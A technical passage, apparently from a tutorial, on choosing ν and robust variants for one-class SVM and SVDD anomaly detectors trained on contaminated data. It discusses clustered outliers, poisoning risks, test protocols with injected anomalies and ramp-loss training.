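Many users guess p. Published studies offer limited help. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) reports that they typically consider contamination between 0 and 20 percent, but experimenters chose that range for their tests. The same difficulty arose in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), which used an isolation forest, a detector that scores a record by how few random splits separate it from the rest. No single value for the expected share of anomalies could be justified, so the study reports results over a full range of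 values. The owner of a contaminated log could similarly train at several values of ν and first inspect the records that fall outside the boundary at all of them.

*RoCA* (2025), which presents a one-class method for time series, tested ν from 0.0001 to 0.1 on water-treatment data and found the method sensitive to the choice. The results looked the same at 0.0001 and 0.0005 because so few samples counted as anomalous, while a much larger ν could damage the model.

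A user who guesses ν also assumes that nobody will plant more anomalies than the guess allows for. If the user expects 30 anomalies and sets ν to allow at most 30 outliers, but an attacker plants 50, at least 20 of them will stay inside the boundary.

The alternative is to start from the number of false alarms that analysts can handle. If they can handle 100 among 10,000 normal connections a day, ν should be about 0.01. Yarbrough, Guimaraes and colleagues (2025) chose this value in *PINCH* for data from gravitational-wave detectors. They trained each model on 10,000 "triggers", or candidate signals, that did not overlap with any known burst of noise, then applied it to triggers that did, to find those caused by the noise. They did not know how many of these there were, so they tried a range of ν. At large values, the share flagged approached ν, even when both the training and test triggers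 came from simulated random noise. At ν = 0.01, the share flagged was more stable, though above 1 percent.

This was reasonable because their training data were selected to be clean. On the contaminated log of 1,000 records, the same ν leaves at least 20 of the 30 anomalies inside the boundary, even if the analysts see few false alarms.

### Testing the boundary with artificial outliers

Tax and Duin wanted to choose ν and the kernel width together without any examples of real outliers. Their method scatters artificial outliers uniformly through a sphere around the training data. The fraction that a trained detector accepts is an estimate of how much of the sphere's volume lies inside its boundary. They then look for the ν and width that minimise

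Λ = λ × (support vectors)/n + (1 − λ) × (artificial outliers accepted)/(artificial outliers generated).

The first term penalises a boundary that is likely to reject normal records, and the second penalises one that encloses too much space. They set λ to ½ and found that its exact value rarely mattered.

A large number of measurements per record is a more serious problem. In many dimensions, even a sphere that fits the data closely consists mostly of space that no reasonable boundary would enclose, so nearly all the artificial outliers are easy to reject. Tax and Duin consider the method feasible up to about 30 dimensions. They tested it below and above that limit on the first texture image, using 100,000 artificial outliers.

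| Features | ν chosen | Target texture rejected | Real outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.00 | 4.9% | 41.9% |
| 35 | 0.00 | 3.0% | 40.0% |
| 12 | 0.01 | 6.5% | 15.6% |

With 160 features, practically no artificial outliers fell inside the boundary, so the optimiser could barely lower the second term by tightening it. With 35 features, setting ν to 0.2 by hand would have cut the share of real outliers accepted to 2.2 percent, but it would also have rejected 15.6 percent of the target texture. The average of the two error rates would have been 8.9 percent instead of 21.5.

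In another image, the detector accepted 98.9 percent of the real outliers, an error that uniform artificial outliers could not reveal. The real outliers resembled a shorter version of the target's straw-like texture and formed a tight cluster within the region the target occupied.

The criterion has an additional bias when the log is contaminated. It counts every training record as good, so each anomaly left outside the boundary counts as an error, and the chosen ν may be too small. An attacker could make this worse by adding a few remote records, because the sphere must enclose all the training data. In ten dimensions, doubling the sphere's radius spreads the artificial outliers over 1,024 times the volume. Fewer of them then land near the real boundary, so a loose boundary is penalised less.

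### Using a few labels

If an analyst can label some records, the simplest approach is to label a random sample and estimate p from it, but small samples give imprecise estimates. If p is 3 percent in a large log, a random sample of 100 records will contain no anomalies about one time in twenty. If the sample contains three, the 95 percent confidence interval for p runs from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point on either side of the estimate takes about 1,100 labels.

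Labelled anomalies can also help choose ν and the kernel width. *Generalized Reference Kernel With Negative Samples For Support Vector One-class Classification* (2025) includes a standard one-class SVM that uses them only for this purpose. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, selects ν from 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 and the kernel width from five values. This directly measures how well the detector finds anomalies, but only the kinds in the labelled set.

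A user who doesn't know the contaminated share can often still get a small set of records known to be clean. The user trains on the contaminated log at several values of ν and counts how many clean records each detector rejects. With 200 clean records, each rejection adds half a percentage point to the measured false-alarm rate, which is fine enough to tell a rate of 2 percent from one of 10. This count doesn't show how many anomalies a detector misses.

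Both uses assume that the labels are right. Poison can be hard to label because each record may be legitimate on its own, as in the chain of harmless uploads from the office log. An analyst who correctly finds nothing wrong with any single upload would mark all 20 as normal, so the estimate of p would not include them.

### Estimating the share from unlabelled data

Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, try to estimate p without labels. They run ten detectors, including a one-class SVM, which give each record ten anomaly scores. They fit a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to these scores and rank the clusters from most to least anomalous. They then calculate the probability that exactly the first cluster, the first two, the first three and so on are anomalous. Combining these probabilities with the cluster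 sizes gives a probability distribution for p, whose mean they use as the estimate.

On 22 datasets, the estimate was off by an average of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the best of 21 other methods. Perini and colleagues then used it to set alarm thresholds for the detectors that had done best with the true share. F1 was about 12 percent lower on average than with the true share. In a quarter of cases it was higher, because the detectors' rankings were imperfect. Results were less accurate on some datasets, including the KDD network data.

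An average error of 2.6 percentage points is small if a fifth of the records are anomalies, but if p is 3 percent, it could put the estimate at 0.4 or 5.6 percent. With 1,000 records, a user who set ν to 0.004 would exclude at most four of the 30 anomalies. The whole distribution is more useful than its mean here because it shows how high p could plausibly be.

The method also depends on several assumptions that an attacker could violate:

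- Each cluster of scores is entirely normal or entirely anomalous. Poison that scores much like ordinary traffic would join a normal cluster and go uncounted.
- A cluster can be anomalous only if every more extreme cluster is too. If rare but legitimate records score as more extreme than the poison, and the method judges them normal, it has to judge the poison normal as well.
- The user can say how likely it is that the data contain no anomalies, and how likely that they contain more than 15 percent. The default is 1 percent for both, and the method in effect caps its estimate of p at 25 percent.

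If the method cannot reconcile the fitted clusters with the user's answer about high contamination after 100 attempts, it sets its contamination estimate to zero. An attacker who could plant a very large, extreme cluster might therefore make a badly contaminated log appear clean.

More recent work tries to avoid estimating the contaminated share. Masakuna and colleagues clean the log before training the detector. They train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses records and reconstructs them, for only ten iterations and track how the similarity between each record and its reconstruction changes. They then delete the records whose changes an isolation forest flags as unusual. The average F1 of the detectors they trained afterwards improved by 11.2 percent, but they left out the one-class SVM because it requires the contaminated share.

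Cleaning would let a user choose ν mainly for its false-alarm rate, but it would also discard some good data. Masakuna and colleagues promise only to keep at least 90 percent of the normal records, so up to 97 of the 970 in the example could be lost. The method deletes records even from a clean log, and it works poorly when contamination is heavy because it relies on anomalies being rare. It also still involves a choice about the contaminated share, now made inside the isolation forest.

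### Library defaults

If the user doesn't set ν, scikit-learn's *OneClassSVM* uses 0.5, according to the current documentation. On the example log, this allows up to 500 records outside the boundary. If 500 records do fall outside, at least 470 of them are normal. In the documentation's example, the detector trains on the five numbers 0, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 1, and flags 0 and 1, or 40 percent of its training data. The user guide warns that the one-class SVM is sensitive to outliers and needs a carefully tuned ν if the training data contain them.

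Extreme records can also affect the default kernel width in scikit-learn, which sets γ to 1 divided by the product of the number of features and the variance of all the values in the training data. For 1,000 records with two features, both scaled to a variance of 1, this gives σ = 1. Adding one record with a value of 100 in one feature raises the overall variance to about 6 and σ to about 2.4. The Gaussian kernel limits how far an extreme record can pull the boundary directly, but with this default, the record can still change the boundary everywhere by widening the kernel. Fixing γ in advance prevents this if the user also fixes the scaling of the features.

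PyOD, a Python library of anomaly detectors, builds on scikit-learn's one-class SVM but uses separate parameters to train the model and to set the alarm threshold. In the source code, Zhao keeps ν at 0.5 for training and adds a second parameter, "contamination", with a default of 0.1. After training, the software replaces the boundary that ν produced with a threshold that, by default, flags the most abnormal tenth of the training records.

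### Setting the alarm threshold after training

The log with 30 isolated anomalies shows why it can help to set the threshold separately from ν. Suppose the kernel is wide enough to make all the normal records look alike. With ν = 0.1, the cap is 0.01, so each anomaly scores 0.01 and each normal record scores 0.7. Any threshold between these values flags all the anomalies and no normal records. With ν = 0.03, every record scores 1/31, and no threshold can separate them. For scattered outliers, it is therefore better to train with ν above the desired alarm rate and lower the threshold afterwards than to set ν equal to that rate. However, ν can be too large. At ν = 1, the score is a plain average over all training points, which followed the shape of the data poorly in the experiments of Schölkopf and colleagues.

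In scikit-learn, the user can get the scores from the function score_samples and compare them with any threshold. The software scales the dual weights to sum to νn instead of 1, so thresholds do not carry over between detectors with different values of ν or n. Dividing the scores by νn puts them on a common scale. (Yarbrough and colleagues flagged only triggers more than 1 unit beyond the boundary at every ν. If their software scaled scores in the same way, this cutoff was stricter at small ν, which may explain part of the difference they saw.)

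*Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (2025) points out that the best new threshold depends on the proportion of anomalies in the data to be judged, which is also unknown. Setting the threshold at the most extreme score in supposedly normal data is also risky, because *DQS* (2025) notes that anomalies in those data make it too lenient. If the aim is a particular false-alarm rate, a separate set of clean records avoids both problems. For a rate of about 1 percent with 500 clean records, the user sets the threshold so that five of them score below it.

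Moving the threshold does not change the order in which the detector ranks records. If anomalies in the training data have made similar new ones score as more normal than some normal records, any threshold strict enough to catch the new anomalies will also reject those normal records. In *Data Depth as a Risk*, 20 of 200 training points came from a second cluster. The one-class SVM accepted new points in that cluster even with ν at 0.15, above the contaminated share of 0.1.

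An attacker can also exploit a threshold that flags a fixed share of the training log. If the share is 1 percent and the attacker planted the ten lowest-scoring records in a log of 1,000, the threshold falls to just above their scores. The detector then flags only those ten and accepts any other anomaly in the log.

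## Checking which contamination the soft boundary excludes

A suitable ν allows a detector to leave every anomaly outside its boundary, but whether it does depends on how the anomalies are arranged. The anomalies it leaves out can still affect where the boundary runs, but Schölkopf and colleagues prove in their 2001 article that small movements of an outlier parallel to w do not change the hyperplane, a property they call resistance.

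### What the resistance result covers

In the office log, with 1,000 records and ν = 0.02, a record outside the boundary has a dual weight at the cap, 0.05. If its image in the feature space shifts by δw, where δ is a small positive number, and all the weights stay the same, w and ρ are both multiplied by 1 + 0.05δ. The scores of all the other records are multiplied by the same factor, so those records stay on the same side of the boundary. The shifted record also stays outside if δ is less than ξ/‖w‖², where ξ is its slack before the shift. The conditions for an optimum then still hold, so the old weights are still the solution, and the hyperplane does not move because w and ρ have changed by the same factor.

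This guarantee applies only to moving an outlier that stays in the training set, so it does not imply that the detector would be the same without the outlier. It also does not cover movement at right angles to w. If the image moves by such a vector v and the weights stay the same, w changes by 0.05v and the hyperplane tilts.

With a Gaussian kernel, the guarantee doesn't cover any possible change to a record. The kernel maps every record to a point at distance 1 from the origin. A small step along w changes that distance, so the shifted point no longer corresponds to any record.

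A record outside the boundary has the maximum possible weight. In the simplified log of 999 nearly identical records and one odd one, the odd record has a weight of 0.05 and the others average about 0.00095. The flagged record therefore counts about 50 times as much in the solution as a typical accepted record.

### How large ν must be to exclude a cluster

A simplified example shows when contamination falls outside the boundary. It is an original calculation from the dual, not a published result. Suppose the normal records form one tight group, and contamination makes up a share p of the records and forms g tight groups of equal size. Records have similarity 1 if they are in the same group and 0 otherwise.

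As in the earlier example with islands of normal records, each record's score is the total weight of its group. Without a cap, each of the g + 1 groups gets a weight of 1/(g + 1), and the detector accepts every record.

The cap allows each record a weight of at most 1/(νn). A contaminating group contains pn/g records, so its total weight is at most p/(gν). The group falls outside the boundary only if this limit is below the equal share of 1/(g + 1), which means

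ν > p(1 + 1/g).

For 200 records with p = 10 percent, there are 20 contaminating records. If they form one cluster, ν must exceed 20 percent. Two clusters of ten need more than 15 percent, and 20 isolated records need only 10.5 percent. (For 30 isolated anomalies in a log of 1,000, the formula gives 3.1 percent, as in the earlier example with a wide kernel.)

At ν = 15 percent, each record's weight is capped at 1/30. If the 20 anomalies are isolated from one another, each can therefore score at most 0.033, while the normal records share the remaining third of the weight and score 0.33. If the anomalies form a single cluster, each one adds to the scores of all the others. Their caps add up to 0.67, but the dual solution gives the cluster only 0.5, so the cap has no effect and the cluster and the normal records tie at 0.5.

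Excluding the cluster can also mean rejecting many normal records. With ν at just over 20 percent, about 40 records can fall outside the boundary, 20 of which are contamination. If the rest are normal, the detector rejects about 20 of the 180 normal records, or 11 percent.

If the contaminating groups differ in size, the same reasoning shows that ν must exceed p plus the share of the largest group to exclude them all. Suppose the 20 records consist of one cluster of ten and ten isolated records. Excluding all 20 then requires ν above 15 percent. At ν = 10 percent, the true contaminated share, the ten isolated records have a weight of 0.05 each. The cluster and the normal group split the remaining half equally, so the detector accepts the cluster. An analyst who inspected the excluded records would find ten anomalies and no false alarms, and might well conclude that ν was set correctly.

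*Data Depth as a Risk* reports a comparable experiment, in which ν was again 15 percent and p was 10 percent. The normal points came from a round Gaussian cloud centred at (−1, −1), and 20 of the 200 points came from an equally wide cloud centred at (2, 2). The kernel had γ = 1, or σ of about 0.71. The one-class SVM gave high scores to the second cloud and good scores to the "bridge" of nearly empty space between the two clouds.

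These data match the simplified example only roughly. The average similarity is 0.2, not 1, between two random points from the same cloud, and about 0.005 between points from different clouds. Spread among the normal points raises the ν the detector needs, because describing them takes more weight, while spread among the contaminating points lowers it, because they support one another less. The 20 percent limit is therefore a rough guide here, although the result agrees with it.

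On the same data, *Data Depth as a Risk* also tested a score based on how easily a two-class SVM, trained separately for each record, can tell that record apart from the rest. The highest-scoring tenth of the plane covered most of the genuine cloud and left out most of the contamination. The drawback is that scoring each record requires its own optimisation.

*Isolation Distributional Kernel* (2020) found a similar problem in data with three normal clusters and a small, remote cluster of anomalies. The one-class SVM scored the remote cluster as more normal than many points at the edges of the normal clusters. An analyst checking the most anomalous records first would therefore have reached those edge points before the remote cluster.

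### How excluded points pull the boundary

Contamination still has weight even when ν is large enough to leave it outside the boundary. The effect is easiest to see in SVDD without a kernel, where the sphere lies in the space of the original measurements.

Suppose the normal records form one tight group, and a cluster containing p = 5 percent of all records lies at a distance L from them. At ν = 20 percent, the cluster falls outside the sphere, and each of its records has a weight of 1/(νn), for a total of p/ν = 0.25. The centre of the sphere is the weighted average of the training points, so it lies 0.25L from the normal records, in the direction of the cluster. The ordinary mean, which excludes no records, would move only 0.05L. The detector is therefore five times as sensitive to this cluster as the mean, although it is meant to be robust.

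The sphere must still reach the normal records, so its radius is also 0.25L. It therefore accepts new records up to 0.5L away, halfway to the excluded cluster. If the normal records have some spread, boundary points on their far side can offset part of the shift, but never by more than 0.75 times the radius of the normal group, while the pull from the cluster grows with L without limit.

A Gaussian kernel limits this pull because no two images in feature space are more than √2 apart. The same cluster can therefore move the centre there by at most 0.25 × √2, or about 0.35, however extreme its measurements are. The table shows how far beyond the normal group, in the direction of the cluster, each detector accepts new records, again for p = 5 percent and ν = 20 percent. Without the cluster, every entry would be zero.

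| Distance to the cluster | Reach without a kernel | Reach with a Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

With the Gaussian kernel, the outlier cluster pulls the boundary most strongly when it is roughly one kernel width away, and hardly at all at four widths. The kernel protects the boundary from distant outliers but not from nearby ones, which matters if an attacker can choose where to place them.

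For remote contamination, the remaining effect can be calculated exactly. If the anomalies have no similarity to any normal record and all of them are outside, they take up p/ν of the total weight. Rescaling the normal records' weights so that they sum to 1 gives the solution for a detector trained on the normal records alone, with

ν′ = (ν − p)/(1 − p).

At ν = 20 percent and p = 5 percent, ν′ is 15.8 percent. The anomalies take up part of the allowance, so the boundary around the normal data is slightly looser than it would be with a clean log and the same ν. This is close to the least harmful form of contamination, but it can mislead because the false-alarm rate tends to fall as more outliers of this kind enter the training set.

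Without a kernel, a point's pull is unlimited because the slack penalty keeps growing as the point moves away. According to *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda, 2014), ordinary SVM classifiers are sensitive to outliers because their penalty is unbounded. Some robust variants limit the penalty. With a Gaussian kernel, scores cannot be negative, so the slack in a one-class SVM cannot exceed ρ even without such a limit.

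### Are one-class SVMs insensitive to outliers?

Nguyen and Ngo (2018), in *Scalable and Interpretable One-class SVMs with Deep Learning and Random Fourier Features*, write that the one-class SVM "is known to be insensitive to noise and outliers in the training data". They give no reference for this claim, which contradicts the warning in the scikit-learn user guide. According to the guide, the outliers in outlier detection also cannot form a dense cluster, because the available methods assume that they lie in low-density regions.

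Nguyen and Ngo warn that methods based on density estimation may assign a high density to many anomalies that lie close together, and so miss them. The calculation above shows the same failure in the one-class SVM. Nguyen and Ngo also describe ν as an upper bound on the fraction of anomalies in the data, a misreading similar to that of Eskin and colleagues.

The largest body of evidence comes from Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015). In *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, they ran eight detectors, without labels, on 25,685 test sets that were mostly built from real data and varied in the share and arrangement of anomalies. They scored each detector by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random anomaly as stranger than a random normal record, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then averaged the log-odds of AUC over the test sets on which at least one detector did better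 than chance. Converted back to AUC, the average is about 0.64 for the one-class SVM and 0.54 for SVDD.

Emmott and colleagues measured clustering as the logarithm of the ratio of the normal records' variance to the anomalies' variance. When this exceeded 0.25, which they describe as highly clustered, the one-class SVM's AUC fell to 0.51 and SVDD's was also 0.51, both close to guessing. Isolation forest dropped from 0.75 to 0.68. The one-class SVM and SVDD were also the two weakest detectors overall, so clustering cannot be their only problem.

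Most detectors that learn without labels perform worse when anomalies are repeated. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, copied the anomalies in their training and test data up to six times. With six copies, the median AUC of the unsupervised detectors fell by 16.43 percent, while the performance of detectors that had labels hardly changed. That median covers 14 unsupervised methods, so it does not show how much the one-class SVM's AUC fell.

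In another of their experiments, the one-class SVM was the best unsupervised detector of clustered anomalies. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the normal records of real datasets and generated new normal records from it. They then multiplied the mixture's means by five to generate the anomalies.

The settings may explain much of the difference. Han and colleagues used default parameters, and PyOD, which supplied most of their unsupervised detectors, sets ν to 0.5. Under the simplified rule, this setting excludes a single remote cluster whenever p is below 25 percent. With ν at 0.05, the same cluster could have ended up inside the boundary. Their clusters also kept the spread of the normal data, so they were not tight. In addition, AUC measures only the ranking.

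The favourable results of Ozbek and colleagues also concern the ranking. At their highest contamination setting, attacks made up about 9.1 percent of the training data, but ν = 0.01 allowed at most 1 percent of the records to fall outside the boundary. At least 89 percent of the attack records must therefore have been inside it. The detector kept its F1 because they replaced that boundary with a threshold chosen using labels.

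The claim of insensitivity is therefore reasonable for scattered, remote outliers if the kernel is Gaussian and ν sufficiently exceeds their share. It is wrong as a general description of the one-class SVM, because a tight cluster of outliers can remain inside the boundary even when ν is well above the contaminated share, and nearby outliers can shift the boundary even when they are excluded.

### Testing a detector with injected anomalies

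Deliberately adding anomalies to a reasonably clean set of training records shows how a particular detector behaves. The protocol of Ozbek and colleagues is a good model, except that the test should keep the boundary that ν sets.

1. Split the clean records into a training set and a test set. Fix the scaling of the features and the kernel width using the clean training set, so that any change in the results comes from the contamination alone.

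2. Prepare two kinds of anomalies. For scattered ones, use unrelated incidents from the past, or draw each feature independently from a range about 10 percent wider than that of the normal data, much as Han and colleagues do. For a cluster, copy one anomalous record many times and add noise of about a tenth of the kernel width. (Multiplying the mean by five is no use if the normal data form a single cloud and the features have a mean of zero.) Keep some anomalies of each kind for testing.

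3. Add each kind separately, at 1, 3, 5 and 10 percent of the final training set. With N clean records, a final share of p takes pN/(1 − p) anomalies, so 1,000 clean records need 111 for a share of 10 percent.

4. Train the detector at the chosen ν, including once with no anomalies for comparison. Each time, count the injected records inside the boundary, the new anomalies of the same kind that the detector accepts, and the clean test records that it flags. The first two counts are misses and the third is false alarms.

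5. Repeat everything with different random selections. Ozbek and colleagues used three, but a small log needs more.

Real incidents are preferable to generated ones. Emmott and colleagues argue that test anomalies should come from a real process that differs from the one behind the normal data, because synthetic data tend to be too easy. Their variance ratio is a quick way to check that the cluster is tighter than the normal records and that the scattered anomalies are not. An artificial cluster is worth testing at several distances from the normal data, since a nearby cluster pulls the boundary more and a remote one may only use up the outlier allowance.

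The table shows the value that ν must exceed, under the simplified rule, to exclude all the injected anomalies from a training set of about 1,000 records. These values can be compared with the results.

| Injected share | One tight cluster | Isolated records |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 3% | 6% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 10.1% |

Real detectors will usually need a larger ν than this, because normal records rarely form one tight group. At ν = 10 percent, a detector might exclude scattered anomalies that make up as much as 5 percent of the training data but begin to accept clustered ones at 3 percent. This would suggest that clustering causes the misses. If the detector missed both kinds at 1 percent, that would suggest that the kernel is too narrow or that the features do not separate the anomalies from normal records.

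Adding attack records at random is a poor simulation of deliberate poisoning. Ozbek and colleagues also tried adding the attack records closest to the mean of the clean data, as an attacker might. At low shares of contamination, this often did less damage than adding attacks at random, but they note that this rule is a simple heuristic and not a worst-case attack. They did not test placing records one by one to move the boundary towards a target.

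If the detector accepts the cluster, the user can check whether a stricter threshold would catch it by moving the threshold until the detector flags, say, 2 percent of the clean test records, and recounting the misses. If the misses disappear, the ranking is sound and only the threshold needs to change. If they remain, retraining with a larger ν may repair the ranking. In the simplified example with a 10 percent cluster, the cluster and the normal records have equal scores at ν = 15 percent, so no threshold can separate them. At ν = 30 percent, the cluster scores 0.33 and the normal records score 0.67.

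## Choosing a robust variant of the kernel methods

If a larger ν still leaves contamination inside the boundary, or causes too many false alarms, the user can change the training problem. The standard problem applies the same penalty per unit of slack to every training point, so points outside the boundary get the largest dual weights and pull the boundary toward them. The published variants adjust the penalty for each point, cap it, or discard some points.

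### Penalties that depend on where a point lies

Amer and colleagues proposed two variants in 2013. Their robust one-class SVM fixes each point's slack before training:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − λD̂ᵢ for every i.

D̂ᵢ is the squared distance from point i's image to the mean of all the training images, divided by the largest such distance. A remote point therefore gets a large slack and has little influence on the boundary. In the dual, the change adds the term λ Σᵢ αᵢD̂ᵢ to the objective, which penalizes weight on remote points.

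ν disappears from the problem, and with it the limit on how many points can fall outside. Every support vector scores exactly ρ − λD̂ᵢ, so it is outside the boundary unless its image coincides with the mean. Amer and colleagues acknowledge that the detector could in theory flag every training point. The user has to set an alarm threshold separately and rely only on the ranking.

Density-weighted SVDD keeps the slack variables but multiplies each by a factor qᵢ, calculated beforehand. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Support Vector Data Description with Truncated Loss Function for Outliers Depression*, give the problem as

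minimise R² + C Σᵢ qᵢξᵢ

subject to the usual SVDD constraints, with qᵢ = 1 − dᵢ / maxⱼ dⱼ,

where dᵢ is the distance from record i to its k-th nearest neighbour. The cap on its dual weight becomes qᵢC. Repeating the earlier counting argument with this cap shows that the factors of the points outside can add up to at most 1/C. With C = 0.05, the sphere can leave out 20 records with a factor of 1, or 100 records with a factor of 0.2. Isolated records therefore use up less of the outlier budget as well as pulling less.

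An attacker could exploit a weakness in the formula by adding one record. Suppose the scattered outliers in a log are five units from their k-th neighbours, and no record is more isolated. Their factor is 0, so they have no influence. If someone adds a record 100 units from everything else, the largest distance becomes 100. The new record's own factor is 0, but the factor of the other outliers rises to 0.95, which restores nearly all their influence.

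Clusters are a problem for both methods. In density-weighted SVDD, each record in a tight cluster of more than k records has its k-th neighbour inside the cluster, so its factor is close to 1. The robust one-class SVM uses distance from the centre, but with a Gaussian kernel this distance depends only on a record's average similarity to the training set, which is also a measure of density.

In the office log, the number of features affects whether twenty identical records look unusual. Suppose ordinary traffic has a bell-shaped distribution in both features and the kernel width σ is 1. The twenty records then have the same average similarity to the log as an ordinary record 3.6 units from the mean, so they still look unusual. With ten such features and the same kernel width, they would look more central than over 99 percent of ordinary records.

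### Switching points off

The second proposal by Amer and colleagues, the eta one-class SVM, gives each training point a switch, ηᵢ:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + Σᵢ ηᵢ max(0, ρ − w·Φ(xᵢ))

subject to ηᵢ ∈ {0, 1} and Σᵢ ηᵢ ≥ βn.

A point with ηᵢ = 0 adds nothing to the objective however low its score, so it has no dual weight and no influence on the boundary. The solver chooses the ηᵢ together with w and ρ. Setting ηᵢ = 0 for any point with positive slack lowers the objective, so without a limit the solver could do this for every point and then raise ρ indefinitely. The last constraint prevents this by requiring ηᵢ = 1 for at least βn points. The user chooses the fraction β, which is unrelated to the multipliers βᵢ in the standard derivation. With 1,000 records and β = 0.97, at most 30 can have ηᵢ = 0.

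The problem is convex in w and ρ when the switches are fixed, but not in all of them together. Amer and colleagues first replace it with a convex approximation, a semidefinite program, which is too expensive for practical use. They then use a simpler procedure:

1. Switch every point on.
2. Train the detector with the switches fixed.
3. Sort the points by slack, keep the βn points with the least slack on, and switch off the rest.
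4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The published formula sets the penalty at 1 per unit of slack, where the standard problem uses 1/(νn). A penalty of 1 produces a hard boundary, so the first round encloses every training point and leaves no slack to sort by. Implementations should restore the factor 1/(νn) or break the ties another way.

Even with that factor, the procedure can fail to exclude a cluster that an exact solution would exclude. In the earlier 200-record example, with one tight cluster of 20 anomalies, the standard detector accepts every record at ν = 15 percent. No record has any slack, so the procedure does not switch off the anomalies and stops with the cluster inside the accepted region. An exact solution with β = 0.9 would switch off all 20 anomalies, because the remaining group lies at a distance of 1 from the origin, while a boundary that accepts both groups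 can be at most 0.71 from it.

The user also has to choose β, which again requires estimating what share of the data is contaminated. If β is too high, the procedure keeps some anomalies in the training data, and if it is too low, the procedure can discard normal records at the edge of the data.

Amer and colleagues compared the detectors on four public datasets. They treated one or more real classes as outliers and randomly sampled them down to between 1.9 and 3.4 percent of the records. They trained and tested on the same data. The last three columns give AUC.

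| Dataset | Records | Outliers | Standard | Robust | Eta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 233 | 3.4% | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Shuttle | 46,464 | 1.9% | 0.994 | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| Breast cancer | 367 | 2.7% | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.983 |
| Satellite | 4,486 | 1.9% | 0.860 | 0.886 | 0.854 |

"Enhancing One-Class Support Vector Machines for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection" calls the eta version the most promising, but its average AUC is less than 0.001 above that of the standard one-class SVM. The robust version's average is slightly below the standard one's. The eta version's clearest gain is in speed. On the shuttle data, it needed 8 support vectors and 4 seconds of computing time, compared with 21,374 support vectors and 747 seconds for the standard SVM.

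The standard detector's support vectors made up 46 percent of the shuttle records, which suggests a large ν. If so, the detector could already exclude far more than the 1.9 percent of records that were outliers, and the experiment could hardly have shown much improvement. The experiment also included no attacks.

### Capping the loss

A bounded loss stops a point's penalty from growing once its slack passes some limit. The simplest example is the ramp loss, which rises with slack up to a cap t and is flat from there on. In the one-class SVM, it gives

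minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ min{max(0, ρ − w·Φ(xᵢ)), t}.

A point's influence on the boundary depends on how much its penalty changes when the boundary moves. Once the penalty has passed its cap, a slight move doesn't change it, so the point's dual weight is zero. *Safe Sample Screening for Robust Support Vector Machine*, a 2019 paper on two-class SVMs, similarly states that with a bounded loss, a noisy sample cannot influence the solution more than any other misclassified point.

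*Safe Sample Screening for Robust Support Vector Machine* clips the loss in this way, which makes the problem non-convex. In a convex problem, the penalty halfway between two slacks is never more than the average of their penalties. With the ramp loss, slacks of 0 and 2t have penalties of 0 and t, which average t/2, but the slack halfway between them has a penalty of t. The objective can therefore have several local minima, and training may stop at a poor one.

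The one-class version has a further problem. If ρ rises past every training point, the total penalty can never exceed t/ν, while the −ρ term keeps falling. The objective has no lowest value, so training has to settle for a local minimum or limit how many points can pass the cap. Kanamori and colleagues set such a limit in their two-class SVM, using a removal share µ that is smaller than ν. Without the class labels, their problem becomes

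minimise ½‖w‖² − (ν − µ)ρ + (1/n) Σᵢ ηᵢ max(0, ρ − w·Φ(xᵢ))

subject to ηᵢ ∈ {0, 1} and Σᵢ ηᵢ ≥ (1 − µ)n.

This variant uses the eta idea but restores ν. At most µn points are switched off, and the counting argument allows at most (ν − µ)n of the others outside the boundary, so the total outside is still at most νn. With 1,000 records, ν = 0.2 and µ = 0.05, up to 50 records have no influence on the boundary, and up to 150 more can be outside it with the maximum weight.

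A classifier's breakdown point is the largest share of contamination it can withstand before it loses all information about the clean data. Kanamori and colleagues prove that the breakdown point of their classifier equals µ if ν and µ satisfy certain inequalities. The proof is for two classes, so it does not show that a one-class detector would reject a cluster.

SVDD with a mixed exponential loss replaces the sharp cap with a gradual one. Zheng, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Robust one-class classification with support vector data description*, introduced it, and its problem can be written as

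minimise R² + C Σᵢ [1 − b exp(−τ₁ξᵢ) − (1 − b) exp(−τ₂ξᵢ)]

subject to the usual SVDD constraints, where b is between 0 and 1 and τ₁ and τ₂ are positive. (Chen and colleagues print the loss without the "1 −" and with plus signs, which would reward slack instead of penalising it.) With b = ½, τ₁ = 5 and τ₂ = 1, a record with a slack of 1 pulls about one fifteenth as hard as a record just outside the sphere. Zheng and colleagues point out that this amounts to a weighted SVDD that calculates its weights automatically during training.

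Capping the loss has limited benefit with a Gaussian kernel because distant points already have little influence on the boundary. In the earlier example with p = 5 percent and ν = 20 percent, excluded clusters at distances of one and three units from the normal records have slacks of about 0.20 and 0.49, respectively. A cap of 0.3 would remove the farther cluster's influence, which was already negligible, but leave the nearer cluster's influence intact.

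### Training with the convex-concave procedure

The usual way to train with a ramp loss relies on an identity given in *Ramp Loss Linear Programming Support Vector Machine*. With u = ρ − w·Φ(xᵢ) and a cap of t, it reads

min{max(0, u), t} = max(0, u) − max(0, u − t).

The first term is the standard penalty, which is convex. The second, with its minus sign, is concave. The convex-concave procedure replaces the concave term with a straight line that touches it at the current solution, which leaves a convex problem that standard methods can solve:

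1. Train the standard one-class SVM.
2. Mark every record whose slack exceeds t.
3. For each marked record, replace −max(0, u − t) with the line −(u − t). For the other records, replace it with zero.
4. Solve the resulting convex problem.
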